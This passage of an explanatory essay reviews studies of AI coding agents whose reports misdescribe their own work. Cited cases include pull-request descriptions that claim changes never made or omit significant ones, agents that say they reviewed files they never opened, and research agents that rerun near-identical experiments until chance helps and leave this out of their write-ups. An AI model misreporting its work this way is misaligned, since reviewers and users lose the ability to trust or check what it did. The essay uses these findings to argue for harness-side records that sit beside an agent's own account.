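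Agents' descriptions of their code are usually about right. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 sets of code changes agents proposed to public projects. An automatic score flagged 1.7% of the descriptions as clearly inconsistent with the code. The score missed nearly half of the inconsistent descriptions in a hand-checked sample, so the true share may be higher. Among 432 descriptions that people judged partly or wholly inconsistent, the most common fault was claiming changes the agent hadn't made (45.4%), followed by leaving out significant changes it had made (22.0%).

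*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also concludes that agents' descriptions generally fit their code, with similarity scores slightly above those for human developers. Similarity is a weak test, though, because a description that covers nine changes and omits a deletion could still score well.

Agents seem less reliable when they report on how they did a job. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files, and in about four fifths of those runs it didn't tell the user. In the runs with these misleading reports, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file.

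*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a better way to train AI. Both repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. One model's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and the other's omitted them. Owen and Bye found that the write-ups weren't directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. The free-prose `rsync` request misled in the same way, by leaving out the deletion.

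An agent's account is still useful because it can explain the reason for a command, which a log of system calls can't do. A request could therefore show both and label the source of each. For `make clean && make`, the agent's line might be "Remove old build files and compile again", and the harness's line might be "Deleted in trial run: all source code and the project's history". Even a reviewer who doesn't understand Makefiles could see that the two don't match.
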